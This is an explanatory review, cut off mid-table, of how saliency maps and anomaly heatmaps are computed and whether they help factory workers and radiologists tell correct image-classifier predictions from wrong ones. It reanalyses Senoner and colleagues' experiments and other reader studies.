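# Do saliency maps help people judge whether an image classifier is right? Evidence from chest X-rays and manufacturing defects

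## What a saliency map shows and what it is asked to reveal

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "lung lesion" or "no lung lesion" for a chest X-ray, or "faultless" or "defective" for a photograph of a circuit board. The best classifiers are deep neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular X-ray received a particular label. The most common way of trying to explain the label is a saliency map, or heatmap, an overlay that colours each part of the image by how much it contributed to the classifier's output, usually red or yellow for a lot and blue for little. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, Müller (2024) notes that the paper introducing one method, Grad-CAM, had by then collected more than 20,000 citations.

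Hospitals and factories want saliency maps because classifiers make mistakes, and the radiologist or inspector who makes the final decision needs some way to tell good predictions from bad ones. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested heatmaps on factory workers in 2021 and on radiologists in 2024. They expected experts with a map to follow the AI more often when it was right and overrule it more often when it was wrong. Others hope that experts will also notice when a model reaches correct answers from the wrong evidence. How much a map could help with these tasks, even in principle, depends on how a computer produces it.

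### From picture to label

A computer stores a greyscale X-ray as a grid of brightness values. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used grids of 320 by 320 and two networks, one of which was a widely used design called DenseNet-121. This network slides small filters over the grid, each of which responds to some local pattern. It then slides further filters over those responses, and repeats this through many layers. Every filter in the last layer produces a feature map, a small grid whose values record how strongly that filter's pattern is present at each place. DenseNet-121 ends with 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 values. The network averages each feature map to a single number, multiplies that number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The total is the class score, which a final formula converts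 to a value between 0 and 1.

A training algorithm, not an engineer, sets the filters and weights. It goes through labelled images, 76,491 in this case, and adjusts the filters and weights a little at a time so that the scores move towards the labels. The network can therefore learn any feature that separates the labels in the training images, whether or not that feature is related to disease.

To turn a score into a label, someone must choose a threshold above which the output counts as "lesion". Chapagai and colleagues chose one for each finding, using images they had kept out of training, to balance missed cases against false alarms. Senoner and colleagues put the scores on a scale from 0 (almost certainly defective, or almost certainly a lesion) to 100, and told participants that anything below 90 suggested a problem.

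A classifier's threshold can be wrong even when its scores rank images fairly well. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from one American hospital and applied it to X-rays from another. The share of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) that it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Yet when an image with edema was paired with one without, the image with edema still had the higher score in about 83% of pairs. The threshold was wrong for the new hospital, and no map of where the score came from would have shown this.

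### How Grad-CAM colours the image

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), starts from the last feature maps because these combine the most complex patterns with a grid that still corresponds to places in the picture.

For every value in a feature map, the computer works out the gradient of the class score, which is how much the score would change if that value rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the whole feature map, and the average becomes the map's weight. A positive weight means that the filter's pattern pushes the score for "lesion" up, a negative one that it pushes the score down. The computer then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together place by place, sets every negative total to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In symbols,

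$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where $y$ is the class score, $A^k$ is feature map number $k$, $i$ and $j$ run over the places in it, $Z$ is the number of places, $\alpha_k$ is the weight and $L$ is the finished map before enlargement.

Take a toy network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 values. Suppose that the filter behind $A^1$ responds to dense round spots, and the filter behind $A^2$ to a texture that in the training images went with healthy lungs:

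$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

If the four gradients on $A^1$ are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, its weight is their average, 0.5. If those on $A^2$ are −0.2, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.5, its weight is −0.4. The weighted sum, before and after zeroing, is

$$0.5A^1-0.4A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0.6\\-1.2&-0.3\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;L=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

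The lower left quarter held fairly strong evidence against a lesion. On the finished map it has the same value as a quarter with no evidence either way, and a viewer sees blue in both. Selvaraju and colleagues defend the zeroing on the ground that negative places probably belong to other classes in the picture, and they report that maps without it mark the target object less well. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog that is sensible. On an X-ray, where the question is whether one finding is present at all, the evidence against it may be exactly what a doctor would like to weigh. (The same paper describes a variant that flips the sign of the gradients and so colours the opposing evidence, but the ordinary overlay leaves it out.)

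The toy map has four values, and enlarging it to 320 by 320 pixels makes it smoother without adding information. Real maps are more detailed, though less so than they look. Selvaraju and colleagues worked with grids of 14 by 14. DenseNet-121 gives 10 by 10, so each value covers a block 32 pixels wide, a tenth of the width of the X-ray. *CheXpert* (2019), which introduced a large public collection of chest X-rays, also describes upscaling a low-resolution map and laying it over the radiograph. The resulting blurred highlight can cover a small nodule along with much of the healthy lung around it. The colours are often relative as well. Chapagai and colleagues, for instance, stretch the colours in their illustrations between the lowest and highest values of each map, so red marks the highest values in that map and may represent a strong or a weak signal.

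### How an anomaly heatmap differs

The factory workers in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues saw a different kind of map, an anomaly heatmap. The AI compared each new photograph with 200 photographs of faultless circuit boards, 50 for each of four board types, and had no examples of defects to learn from. It used the structural similarity index, which usually compares two pictures window by window for brightness, contrast and structure, and averages the results into a figure between 0 (no similarity) and 1 (identical). Senoner and colleagues rescaled the index to run up to 100 and showed it to the workers as a quality score. The heatmap colours each part of the image by how far it departs from the faultless boards.

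Suppose, to simplify, that the four quarters of a board have similarities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.58. Their average is 0.88, so the score is 88, and the AI rejects the board because the score is below 90. The map highlights the last quarter, which accounts for seven-eighths of the board's shortfall from perfect similarity. Here the map comes close to showing how much each part of the board lowered the score.

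Chapagai and colleagues point out that a Grad-CAM map also adds up to the class score, less the constant, before its negative values are set to zero, if the network finishes by averaging its feature maps, as DenseNet-121 does. In such a network, the gradients on any one feature map are all equal. If that had been true in the toy example, with gradients of 0.5 on one map and −0.4 on the other, the four values 2.0, 0.6, −1.2 and −0.3 would have summed to the score less the constant, 1.1. The finished map sums to 2.6 because zeroing removes 1.5 of evidence against the class.

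A worker can still check an anomaly heatmap by eye because the heatmap marks a visible difference. The workers at Siemens could compare the board under inspection with a reference photograph of a faultless one. Grad-CAM instead marks places where learned filters responded, and there is no reference photograph for those responses. But an anomaly is not necessarily a defect, and Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as reasons this kind of AI makes mistakes.

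Two other methods colour individual pixels. A gradient map, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) use in *Right for the Right Reasons*, marks each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the output. Once the score has levelled off, however, the gradient can be zero even for a pixel that mattered. To address this, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method adds up the gradients as the picture changes step by step from a black image to the real one, so that the pixels' shares sum to the difference between the two images' scores.

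### Three judgements

A person who looks at an image, a prediction and a saliency map may be trying to judge whether the disease or defect is there, whether the prediction is correct, or whether the model relies on the right evidence. Müller similarly distinguishes image-focused tasks, in which people classify the image with the AI's help, from AI-focused tasks, in which they try to anticipate the AI's output or find its biases.

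Judging whether a prediction is correct is only loosely connected to judging what evidence the model used. With a yes-or-no label, a radiologist who is certain whether a lesion is present already knows whether the prediction is correct, so a map can help catch errors only when the radiologist has some doubt. That certainty doesn't reveal what evidence the model used, because a correct label could be based on any evidence.

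This matters because a classifier may rely on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the correct label in the training data but is not the disease or defect itself, such as a text marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. Ross and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by adding a small grey square to a corner of every picture in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the squares, their network identified 96% of new images correctly. With them, it identified 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. Gradient maps highlighted the square.

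Selvaraju and colleagues found a less artificial case with Grad-CAM. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

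Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know. The phrase also suits a single prediction that is correct and rests on evidence a competent expert would accept.

A saliency map's faithfulness is easily confused with its localisation. Faithfulness is the degree to which the map shows what the model used, and localisation is the degree to which it covers the place where experts mark the disease or defect. If a model flags lesions by the hospital's text marker, a faithful map highlights the marker and has no localisation, while a map that covers the lesion has excellent localisation but misrepresents the model. Poor localisation may therefore result from a problem with the map or with the model, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish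 the two. This section assumes for now that the maps are perfectly faithful, although later tests put that in doubt, and considers what an expert would see.

### Four combinations of prediction and reason

A prediction can be right or wrong, and either kind can rest on the right or wrong evidence. A wrong prediction has the "right reason" if the model used the feature an expert would examine but misjudged it. The cases below are hypothetical. A perfect map marks everything the model used and nothing else.

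| | Chest X-ray | Circuit board | What a perfect map marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right prediction, right reason | The model flags a lesion because of a nodule, and the nodule is a tumour. | The model rejects a board because of the bare spot where a capacitor is missing. | The nodule; the bare spot |
| Right prediction, wrong reason | The patient has a tumour, but the flag comes from the text marker of a hospital that treats many cancer patients. | A capacitor is missing, but the rejection comes from a speck of dust elsewhere. | The text marker; the dust |
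| Wrong prediction, wrong reason | The same text marker triggers a flag on healthy lungs. | A speck of dust triggers the rejection of a faultless board. | The text marker; the dust |
| Wrong prediction, right reason | The model flags a round shadow in the lung, which is only a blood vessel seen end-on. | The model rejects a board because of a capacitor in an unusual colour, which is an approved substitute. | The shadow; the capacitor |

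The last column distinguishes right reasons from wrong ones, but not right predictions from wrong ones. Even a perfect map highlights a round structure in the lung the same way whether it is a tumour or a vessel. The radiologist has to examine the spot to tell which it is, so the map helps catch errors only by showing where to look.

A saliency map that highlights the text marker is a stronger warning. It gives a radiologist good reason to distrust the model, but the patient may still have a tumour. A radiologist who rightly dismisses the model's evidence could miss that tumour by rejecting the label too.

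*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) gives an actual example of each pattern, both from a network that classifies everyday photographs. In the first photograph, the network correctly identifies a train, and the map marks the rails beneath it, which suggests that the network may have learned to detect rails. The network also reports a train in the second photograph, which has none, and the map marks some edges near the bottom that look like rails. The map makes the mistake understandable, but a hurried viewer could take that as a reason to accept the label.

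On chest X-rays, wrong predictions usually come with maps that look reasonable. In a study by Chapagai and colleagues, between 47% and 66% of the findings that two networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. For each map, the team divided the share of its colour that fell on the chest by the share of the picture that the chest occupies, so an evenly spread map would score 1. With DenseNet-121, the typical score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags. This measure is crude, since a map can lie on the chest and still highlight the wrong part of the lung. Still, Chapagai and colleagues argue persuasively that a confident false alarm arises from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest just as real evidence does.

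Missed disease is even harder for a saliency map to reveal. The usual overlay colours evidence for the finding, and a model that misses a tumour may not have responded to it at all. Even a map that perfectly reflects the model is then blank where the radiologist needs a pointer. Alternatively, the model may have responded to the tumour but given a score just below the threshold, in which case the map highlights the tumour beside the label "no lesion".

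### Measuring what the person does

Accuracy, the share of images people judge correctly, is misleading when most images show no disease or defect. Senoner and colleagues used 172 faultless boards and 28 defective ones, so a worker who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time without finding a single defect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a disease or defect and the accuracy on images without one, so the same worker would score 50%.

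Balanced accuracy measures the person's own decisions, and two more figures describe how the person uses the AI. The follow rate is the share of the AI's correct predictions that the person accepts, and the overrule rate is the share of its wrong predictions that the person rejects. Accepting a wrong prediction is overreliance, so the overreliance rate is 100% minus the overrule rate.

In a hypothetical set of 100 X-rays, 20 show a lesion and 80 do not. The AI is right on 16 of the 20 and 74 of the 80, so 90 of its predictions are correct and 10 are wrong. One radiologist reads the images with only the AI's score, and an equally skilled colleague reads them with the score and a saliency map.

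| | Score only | Score and map |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | 72 of 90 (80%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Overrule rate | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Overreliance | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Lesions found | 17 of 20 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Clear images judged correctly | 61 of 80 (76%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.6% | 85.0% |

The map improved the radiologist's balanced accuracy but made the radiologist worse at catching the AI's errors. A highlight on a plausible spot makes it easier to agree with the AI, and as the tumour and the vessel showed, the spot can be plausible whether the prediction is right or wrong. The radiologist therefore accepts more of the 90 correct predictions, but also more of the 10 wrong ones.

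The trade depends on how good the AI is. If it is right on a fraction $a$ of the images, and the follow rate and overrule rate are $F$ and $O$, the person answers correctly on a fraction

$$aF+(1-a)O$$

of them. With $a=0.9$, one percentage point of follow rate is worth nine of overrule rate, and the map lifts the share of correct answers from 78% to 85%. Keep both readers' rates and give them an AI that is right on only 60 images in 100, and the share falls from 72% without the map to 70% with it.

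## The experiment with factory workers and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues measured how often experts followed or overruled an AI on tasks close to their own jobs, in one experiment with circuit boards and another with chest X-rays. Their paper, published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2024, reports that heatmaps improved decisions in both settings. Other papers cite it for that result, including *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper on explainable AI and people's awareness of their own knowledge. The improvement looks solid, but the study is much weaker evidence that heatmaps help people catch an AI's errors, because the AI made only five errors in each experiment.

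### The two tasks

The first experiment took place in summer 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Fifty-six people took part. They were everyone available on one shift, including production workers, quality engineers and team leaders, and all knew the products. Each went through 200 photographs of circuit boards in random order and clicked "approve" or "reject". Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing component or one fitted the wrong way round. Participants could also see the AI's quality score and, as is normal at Siemens, a photograph of a faultless board. They knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often it did. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board.

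Each worker was randomly assigned to see either the score alone or the score with an anomaly heatmap laid over the photograph. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the heatmap.

The second experiment ran online in February and March 2024 with radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist judged whether a lung lesion was visible in each of 50 X-rays from the CheXpert collection, seven of which showed at least one. A panel beside the X-ray enlarged the area under the mouse. A DenseNet-121 produced the score, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmap. The team rescaled the network's output so that its threshold fell at 90, as in the factory. The time limit was again 35 minutes, though a typical radiologist spent about ten seconds on each X-ray.

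The team followed preregistered rules and excluded anyone who failed the tutorial, ran out of time, approved every board, gave every X-ray the same answer, or scored more than three standard deviations below their group's average. That left 48 workers (22 with the score alone, 26 with the heatmap) and 113 radiologists (61 with the score alone, 52 with the heatmap). The workers and the radiologists each averaged nearly 14 years of experience.

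The team also gave the factory task to lay people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Senoner and colleagues say in their supplement that they chose the boards over the X-rays because a faultless board always looks the same, so a lay person can compare it with the reference photograph, whereas healthy chests differ a great deal. The final sample was 430 people in three groups, one of which worked without AI.

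### What the heatmaps changed

Workers with the score alone reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, and workers with the heatmap reached 96.3%. The difference of 7.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, of 3.3 to 12.0. Workers with the heatmap also found more of the defects, 93.0% compared with 82.0% (a difference of 11.0 points, interval 3.6 to 18.4). Of the 26 workers with heatmaps, 19 did better than the 95.6% the AI would have reached alone.

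The gain among radiologists was smaller, at 4.7 points (from 79.1% to 83.8%, with an interval of 1.1 to 8.3 points). The lesion detection rate was 90.4% both with and without heatmaps. The interval for that difference runs from 4.5 points lower with heatmaps to 4.4 points higher, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Senoner and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists being cautious with or without a heatmap, because a missed lesion has worse consequences than an unnecessary CT scan.

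Heatmaps did not noticeably slow people down. Workers took about five seconds per board and radiologists between ten and eleven seconds per X-ray, with no significant difference in either experiment between those who saw heatmaps and those who didn't.

Lay people scored 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the AI's score, and 87.6% with both the AI's score and a heatmap. The AI's score raised their result by nine points, and the heatmap raised it by another 6.3 (interval 2.8 to 9.7). With the heatmap, the lay people, who had probably never inspected a circuit board, came within a point of Siemens employees who had only the AI's score.

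| | Workers, score alone | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score alone | Radiologists, with heatmap | Lay people, score alone | Lay people, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Follow rate | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
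| Overrule rate | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% | 65.8% | 79.1% |

The follow rate rose in all three samples. The overrule rate rose for both workers and lay people on the circuit boards but fell on the X-rays.

### Where the extra correct decisions came from

The supplement contains a confusion matrix for each experiment, a table that compares the AI's predictions with the truth. In the factory, the AI flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards and passed 169 of the 172 faultless ones. On the X-rays, it flagged five of the seven with lesions and cleared 40 of the 43 without. It made five errors in each experiment, with two misses and three false alarms.

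Senoner and colleagues do not combine these counts with the follow and overrule rates, but anyone can. The figures from here to the end of this part are a reconstruction from published averages, so their decimals are approximate. For a factory worker, the heatmap added

$$195\times(0.986-0.935)+5\times(0.969-0.864)=9.945+0.525=10.47$$

correct decisions in 200. The first term comes from the follow rate and the second from the overrule rate. About 10 of the 10.5 extra correct decisions came from agreeing with the AI when it was right. Better error-catching contributed half a board per person.

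Going by the detection rates, workers with the score alone found about 23 of the 28 defects, although the AI had flagged 26. They overruled 86.4% of the AI's five wrong predictions, or about 4.3 on average. Only three of those five were false alarms, so the workers must also have caught at least one of the two defects the AI missed. That means they approved four or five boards that the AI had rightly flagged, compared with about two for workers with the heatmap. Workers also rejected about eight faultless boards each without the heatmap and fewer than one with it.

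A plausible explanation is that a worker who sees only a score of, say, 85 knows there may be a problem but not where it is on a crowded board. With ten seconds to look, the worker may find nothing and click "approve". A bright patch on the faulty component shows the worker where to look. On a faultless board, a map without bright patches may also lead the worker to stop looking.

For a radiologist the same sum is

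$$45\times(0.821-0.724)+5\times(0.508-0.577)=4.365-0.345=4.02$$

correct decisions in 50. Radiologists with heatmaps agreed with more correct predictions and rejected slightly fewer wrong ones.

All four of these extra correct decisions were on X-rays without a lesion. Given the balanced accuracies and detection rates, radiologists judged $2\times79.1-90.4=67.8\%$ of the lesion-free images correctly with the score alone and $2\times83.8-90.4=77.2\%$ with the heatmap. Over the 43 lesion-free images, that is about 14 false alarms per radiologist without the heatmap and 10 with it. Both groups found an average of 6.3 of the seven lesions.

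Four fewer false alarms in 43 is a benefit, since in practice a false alarm could send a healthy patient for a CT scan. But the AI raised only three false alarms. The radiologists raised far more, and the heatmap brought them closer to the AI. Perhaps radiologists who had doubts about a faint shadow dropped them when they saw that the map left it blue. The experiment can't confirm this, but if it did happen, the same reassurance would be dangerous on an X-ray where the AI had missed a lesion.

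### Did anyone get better at catching errors?

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to raise both rates, but none of their four preregistered hypotheses concerns wrong predictions. The closest one is that heatmaps raise trust, which they measured as the share of correct predictions that people did not overrule.

The difference in overrule rates was statistically significant for the factory workers (P = 0.007, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if heatmaps had no effect) and for lay people (P < 0.001). For the radiologists, the paper reports the two percentages, 57.7% and 50.8%, but no significance test.

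The counts in this paragraph are also a reconstruction, but they reproduce the published rates to the decimal. The 22 workers with the score alone faced five wrong predictions each, 110 in all, and accepted 15. The 26 workers with heatmaps faced 130 and accepted four. Radiologists with the score alone accepted 129 of 305 wrong predictions, and those with heatmaps accepted 128 of 260.

A rough calculation that treats the radiologists' 565 decisions as independent gives a 95% interval for the change in their overrule rate from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of one. So the experiment doesn't establish that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching errors, but it gives no sign that heatmaps made them better, and a large improvement is unlikely for these five X-rays. The team's tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a difference in the expected direction, and a fall of any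 size would have come out as "not significant".

To measure how well people told the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones, one can subtract the share of wrong predictions they accepted from the share of correct predictions they accepted. Someone who accepted every correct prediction and rejected every wrong one would score 100 points, and someone who accepted both equally often would score zero.

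| | Score alone | With heatmap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 79.9 | 95.5 | +15.6 |
| Lay people | 58.7 | 74.3 | +15.6 |
| Radiologists | 30.1 | 32.9 | +2.8 |

On the circuit boards, heatmaps made people distinctly better at judging the AI. On the X-rays, they mostly made radiologists agree with the AI more often, by 9.7 percentage points when it was right and 6.9 when it was wrong. If those increases held, heatmaps would still improve overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong on more than about 58% of the images. They could therefore suit a hospital that wants fewer mistakes in total, but the experiment did not find that they help radiologists notice when the AI fails.

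The published averages also give some idea of which errors the radiologists accepted. They found 6.3 of the seven lesions although the AI flagged only five, so both groups must have caught at least 1.3 of the two it missed. That leaves at most 1.6 rejections of the three false alarms for radiologists with the score alone, and at most 1.2 for those with heatmaps. This fits what Chapagai and colleagues found on chest X-rays, where the maps for false alarms lay on the chest as much as the maps for correct flags did.

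People who accept a wrong prediction were not necessarily misled by the AI, though. Even with the score alone, radiologists reported a lesion on about a third of the images that had none. Some of them would surely have reported one on the AI's three false alarms without its help. All such cases are officially called overreliance, but in some of them the doctor and the AI may have made the same mistake independently.

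The 113 radiologists all judged the same five wrong predictions. Each X-ray accounts for 20 percentage points of the overrule rate, so one false alarm with an unusually convincing or unconvincing map could have changed the result. Recruiting more radiologists would make the estimate for those five images more precise, but it would not show whether the images are typical. The same objection applies to the factory's better result.

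### Why the boards and the X-rays might differ

Senoner and Feuerriegel wrote in *Augmented intelligence*, an article for the World Economic Forum, that Siemens workers with heatmaps knew better when to trust the AI and when to rely on their own expertise. The factory results support this. Several features of the factory task could explain why the same did not happen with the X-rays.

The type of map may matter, because an anomaly heatmap can help even when the AI misses a defect. The quality score summarises the whole image, so a small defect may leave it above 90 while the heatmap still shows a bright patch on the faulty component. Anyone who looks at the patch can overrule the score. A Grad-CAM map, however, may be blank when the network misses a lesion.

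The reference photograph may have mattered just as much, since workers could use it to check whatever the heatmap highlighted. Radiologists had no comparison image in the experiment, although in hospitals they can sometimes use an earlier X-ray of the same patient to see whether a shadow is new.

A defect on a circuit board, such as a missing capacitor, is also usually obvious once someone has found it, whereas a round shadow in the lung can remain doubtful even after a heatmap highlights it. The overrule rates partly support this explanation. When they saw only the AI's score, without a heatmap, workers rejected 86.4% of wrong predictions and radiologists only 57.7%, so the AI's errors were easier to recognise on the boards.

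The AI was also more accurate in the factory task than in the radiology task, with a balanced accuracy of 95.6% against 82.2%. Participants did not know these figures, but they may have formed an impression of the AI's accuracy as they worked. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated the AI's performance against their expectations on a scale of 1 to 7. Factory workers with the score alone gave it 5.0, and those with heatmaps gave it 6.1. Radiologists gave it 4.5 in both groups. Heatmaps seem to have made radiologists agree with the AI more often without raising their opinion of it, although Senoner and colleagues report no statistical tests on these answers.

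Expertise is a less likely explanation. Lay people overruled more wrong predictions when they had the heatmap, although they had no professional knowledge of the boards. But they used the same AI, the same kind of map and the same reference photographs as the workers, so we can't tell from their results which of these made the difference. The two expert experiments also differed in the number of images, the location and the participants' familiarity with what they saw. Separating the causes would require testing new groups, such as workers without a reference photograph or radiologists with an earlier X-ray for comparison.

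The effect of a heatmap may also depend on the individual fault. *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* describes a simulated inspection of chocolate bars in which heatmaps had no overall effect on how many faulty bars people discarded. People discarded more bars with the heatmap than without it when the faults were large but inconspicuous, and fewer when the faults were smaller but more conspicuous. If heatmaps can have opposite effects within one task, five wrong predictions are weak evidence for comparing two tasks.

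### Objections and the authors' replies

The results depend little on the use of one-sided tests or on differences in experience between the groups. One-sided tests make it easier to reach significance, but the team also ran regressions with two-sided tests. The P-value for the radiologists' balanced accuracy was 0.004 in the one-sided test and 0.010 in the regression. In both experiments, the people with heatmaps happened to have more experience, by about three and a half years on average. After the team adjusted for this and other characteristics, the gain remained between 7.5 and 8.1 points for workers and at about 4.5 points for radiologists.

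The exclusions don't explain the main results either. With all 56 workers included, the gain in balanced accuracy is 8.1 points, and with all 118 radiologists who completed the task it is 4.4. The team also tried other combinations of its exclusion rules, and the radiologists' gain fell just short of significance in only one, where it was 4.0 points. The exclusions do affect the finding about speed. Six workers ran out of time, and five of them had the score alone. Comparing only those who finished therefore leaves out slow workers mainly from the score-only group, so heatmaps may have saved more time in the factory than reported. The losses were much larger among lay people, with only half of the 861 who started remaining in the final sample.

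Prevalence is a more serious problem, because 14 percent of the images in each experiment showed a defect or lesion, which is more than the participants would see at work. The supplement gives a rate of roughly one in 500 chest X-rays for lung nodules. Senoner and colleagues reply that both groups saw the same images, so prevalence probably had minimal impact on the findings. That makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the size of the gain could still be different at a realistic prevalence. By the reconstruction above, a radiologist with the score alone reported lesions on about 20 of the 50 X-rays. That rate would be unworkable in a clinic where only one X-ray in 500 had a nodule, so radiologists in practice presumably raise far fewer false alarms, which leaves fewer for a heatmap to prevent.

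The team did not include a group of experts working without AI, so that it would have enough people in the two groups it most wanted to compare. As a result, the experiments can't show whether the radiologists did better with the AI, with or without a heatmap, than they would have done alone. They also can't show how many of the AI's five errors radiologists would have made anyway, which one would need to know to call their agreement with the AI overreliance.

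Every heatmap in the experiments pointed to a place in the image and was also presented as the reason for the score. The studies had no comparison group that saw only an arrow or a circle, which would mark the place without explaining the score. If workers had done equally well with an arrow, the benefit would have come from knowing where to look rather than from the explanation. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2024), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, conclude that aids like these heatmaps can discourage people from putting effort into their own analysis, with large differences between individuals. An arrow might well have the same effect.

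It would also have been useful to show some radiologists meaningless maps, with coloured patches unrelated to the network's calculations. If they too had agreed more often with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, then at least part of the effect would come from the mere presence of a map. This possibility is hard to dismiss for the radiologists, since the maps they saw increased their agreement with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues compared their Grad-CAM maps with maps from two other methods for the eight X-rays that the AI had flagged, and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. The methods therefore broadly agree, but this doesn't show that any of them reflects what the network used. The team acknowledges that explanations can be unreliable and lead to misleading conclusions.

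Netland, one of the authors, acknowledges funding from Siemens. According to the paper, the funders had no control over the research. Senoner, another author, is now chief executive of EthonAI, a company in Zurich.

Neither experiment included a model known to use a shortcut, and nobody asked the participants what evidence the AI had relied on. The X-ray network was trained on images from the same collection as the test images. If it had learned a shortcut that works throughout that collection, it would have given correct answers, and a radiologist who accepted them would have counted as following the AI properly. The experiments therefore don't show whether a heatmap helps an expert tell if a model's correct answer is based on relevant evidence.

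Senoner and colleagues contrast their results with a 2023 *JAMA* trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. Participants in that trial also saw deliberately biased models, which Senoner and colleagues suggest may have lowered their trust and, with it, the benefit of the explanations. If they are right, their own larger gains apply to situations in which the AI gives people little reason to distrust it.

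## Reader experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

Five wrong predictions are too few to settle whether saliency maps help experts catch an AI's errors. Other teams have given readers an AI that was wrong on between a fifth and nearly half of the images. Where a team could isolate the effect of the maps, they improved decisions little or not at all on average. Readers were more inclined to accept a prediction when its map looked plausible and less inclined when it looked odd, but both kinds of map appeared with right and wrong predictions.

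### Asking the same reader twice

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) had three radiologists judge each of 160 chest X-rays twice, first with the network's prediction and then with a saliency map as well. Of these X-rays, 110 showed a pneumothorax, a leak of air between the lung and the chest wall that can be life-threatening. The radiologists found the pneumothorax in 211 of 330 readings (64%) with the prediction alone and in 216 (65%) with the map added. On the X-rays without a pneumothorax, they were right in 126 of 150 readings (84%) both times.

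Wollek and colleagues also report these counts separately for the X-rays the network classified correctly, and subtracting them from the totals gives the counts for the ones it got wrong. The network was wrong on 70 of the 160 X-rays, with 40 missed pneumothoraces and 30 false alarms. On those 70, the radiologists gave 119 right answers out of 210 before they saw the map and 121 afterwards. Over all 160 X-rays, they gave five more right answers out of 480 after seeing the map. The team calls the study exploratory and does not claim statistical significance.

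Even those five may have little to do with what the network used. Seventy of the X-rays came with a Grad-CAM map, which brought no gain. Another 70 came with a map from a newer method for vision transformers, networks that cut the picture into patches and calculate how strongly each patch bears on the others. Here the radiologists found three more pneumothoraces. The team made the remaining 20 maps itself, ten from experts' outlines of the pneumothorax and ten from random noise. At least two of the five extra detections must therefore have come on X-rays whose maps had no connection with the network's calculations. An accurate pointer could have produced them, and so could a second look. (Random maps are a control that Senoner and colleagues lacked, but ten of them are too few to show much.)

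The radiologists did far worse where the network had missed the pneumothorax. With the prediction alone, they found it in 49 of 120 readings of those X-rays (41%), compared with 162 of 210 (77%) where the network had flagged it. Adding the saliency map raised the count for the missed cases from 49 to 51. Wollek and colleagues suspect that the wrong predictions biased the radiologists. That is plausible, but a pneumothorax that a network misses may also be harder for people to see, and the radiologists never judged the X-rays without a prediction.

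All three radiologists co-wrote the paper. They said afterwards that the maps had helped them understand the model's weaknesses, such as its focus on chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. So experts can notice a shortcut on a map, at least when they belong to the team studying the model, but the experiment did not measure how reliably they do so.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), participants instead saw the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis. The X-rays showed parts of the arm, from the fingers to the upper arm, rather than the chest. The 94 participants were radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, including 54 students. Each received three examinations chosen at random from a set of 21, nine of which the AI had got wrong. For every image, the participant decided whether it showed an abnormality, saw the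 heatmap and answered again. The AI's diagnosis, with its confidence as a percentage, appeared only after the last image of the examination.

| Share of correct answers | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
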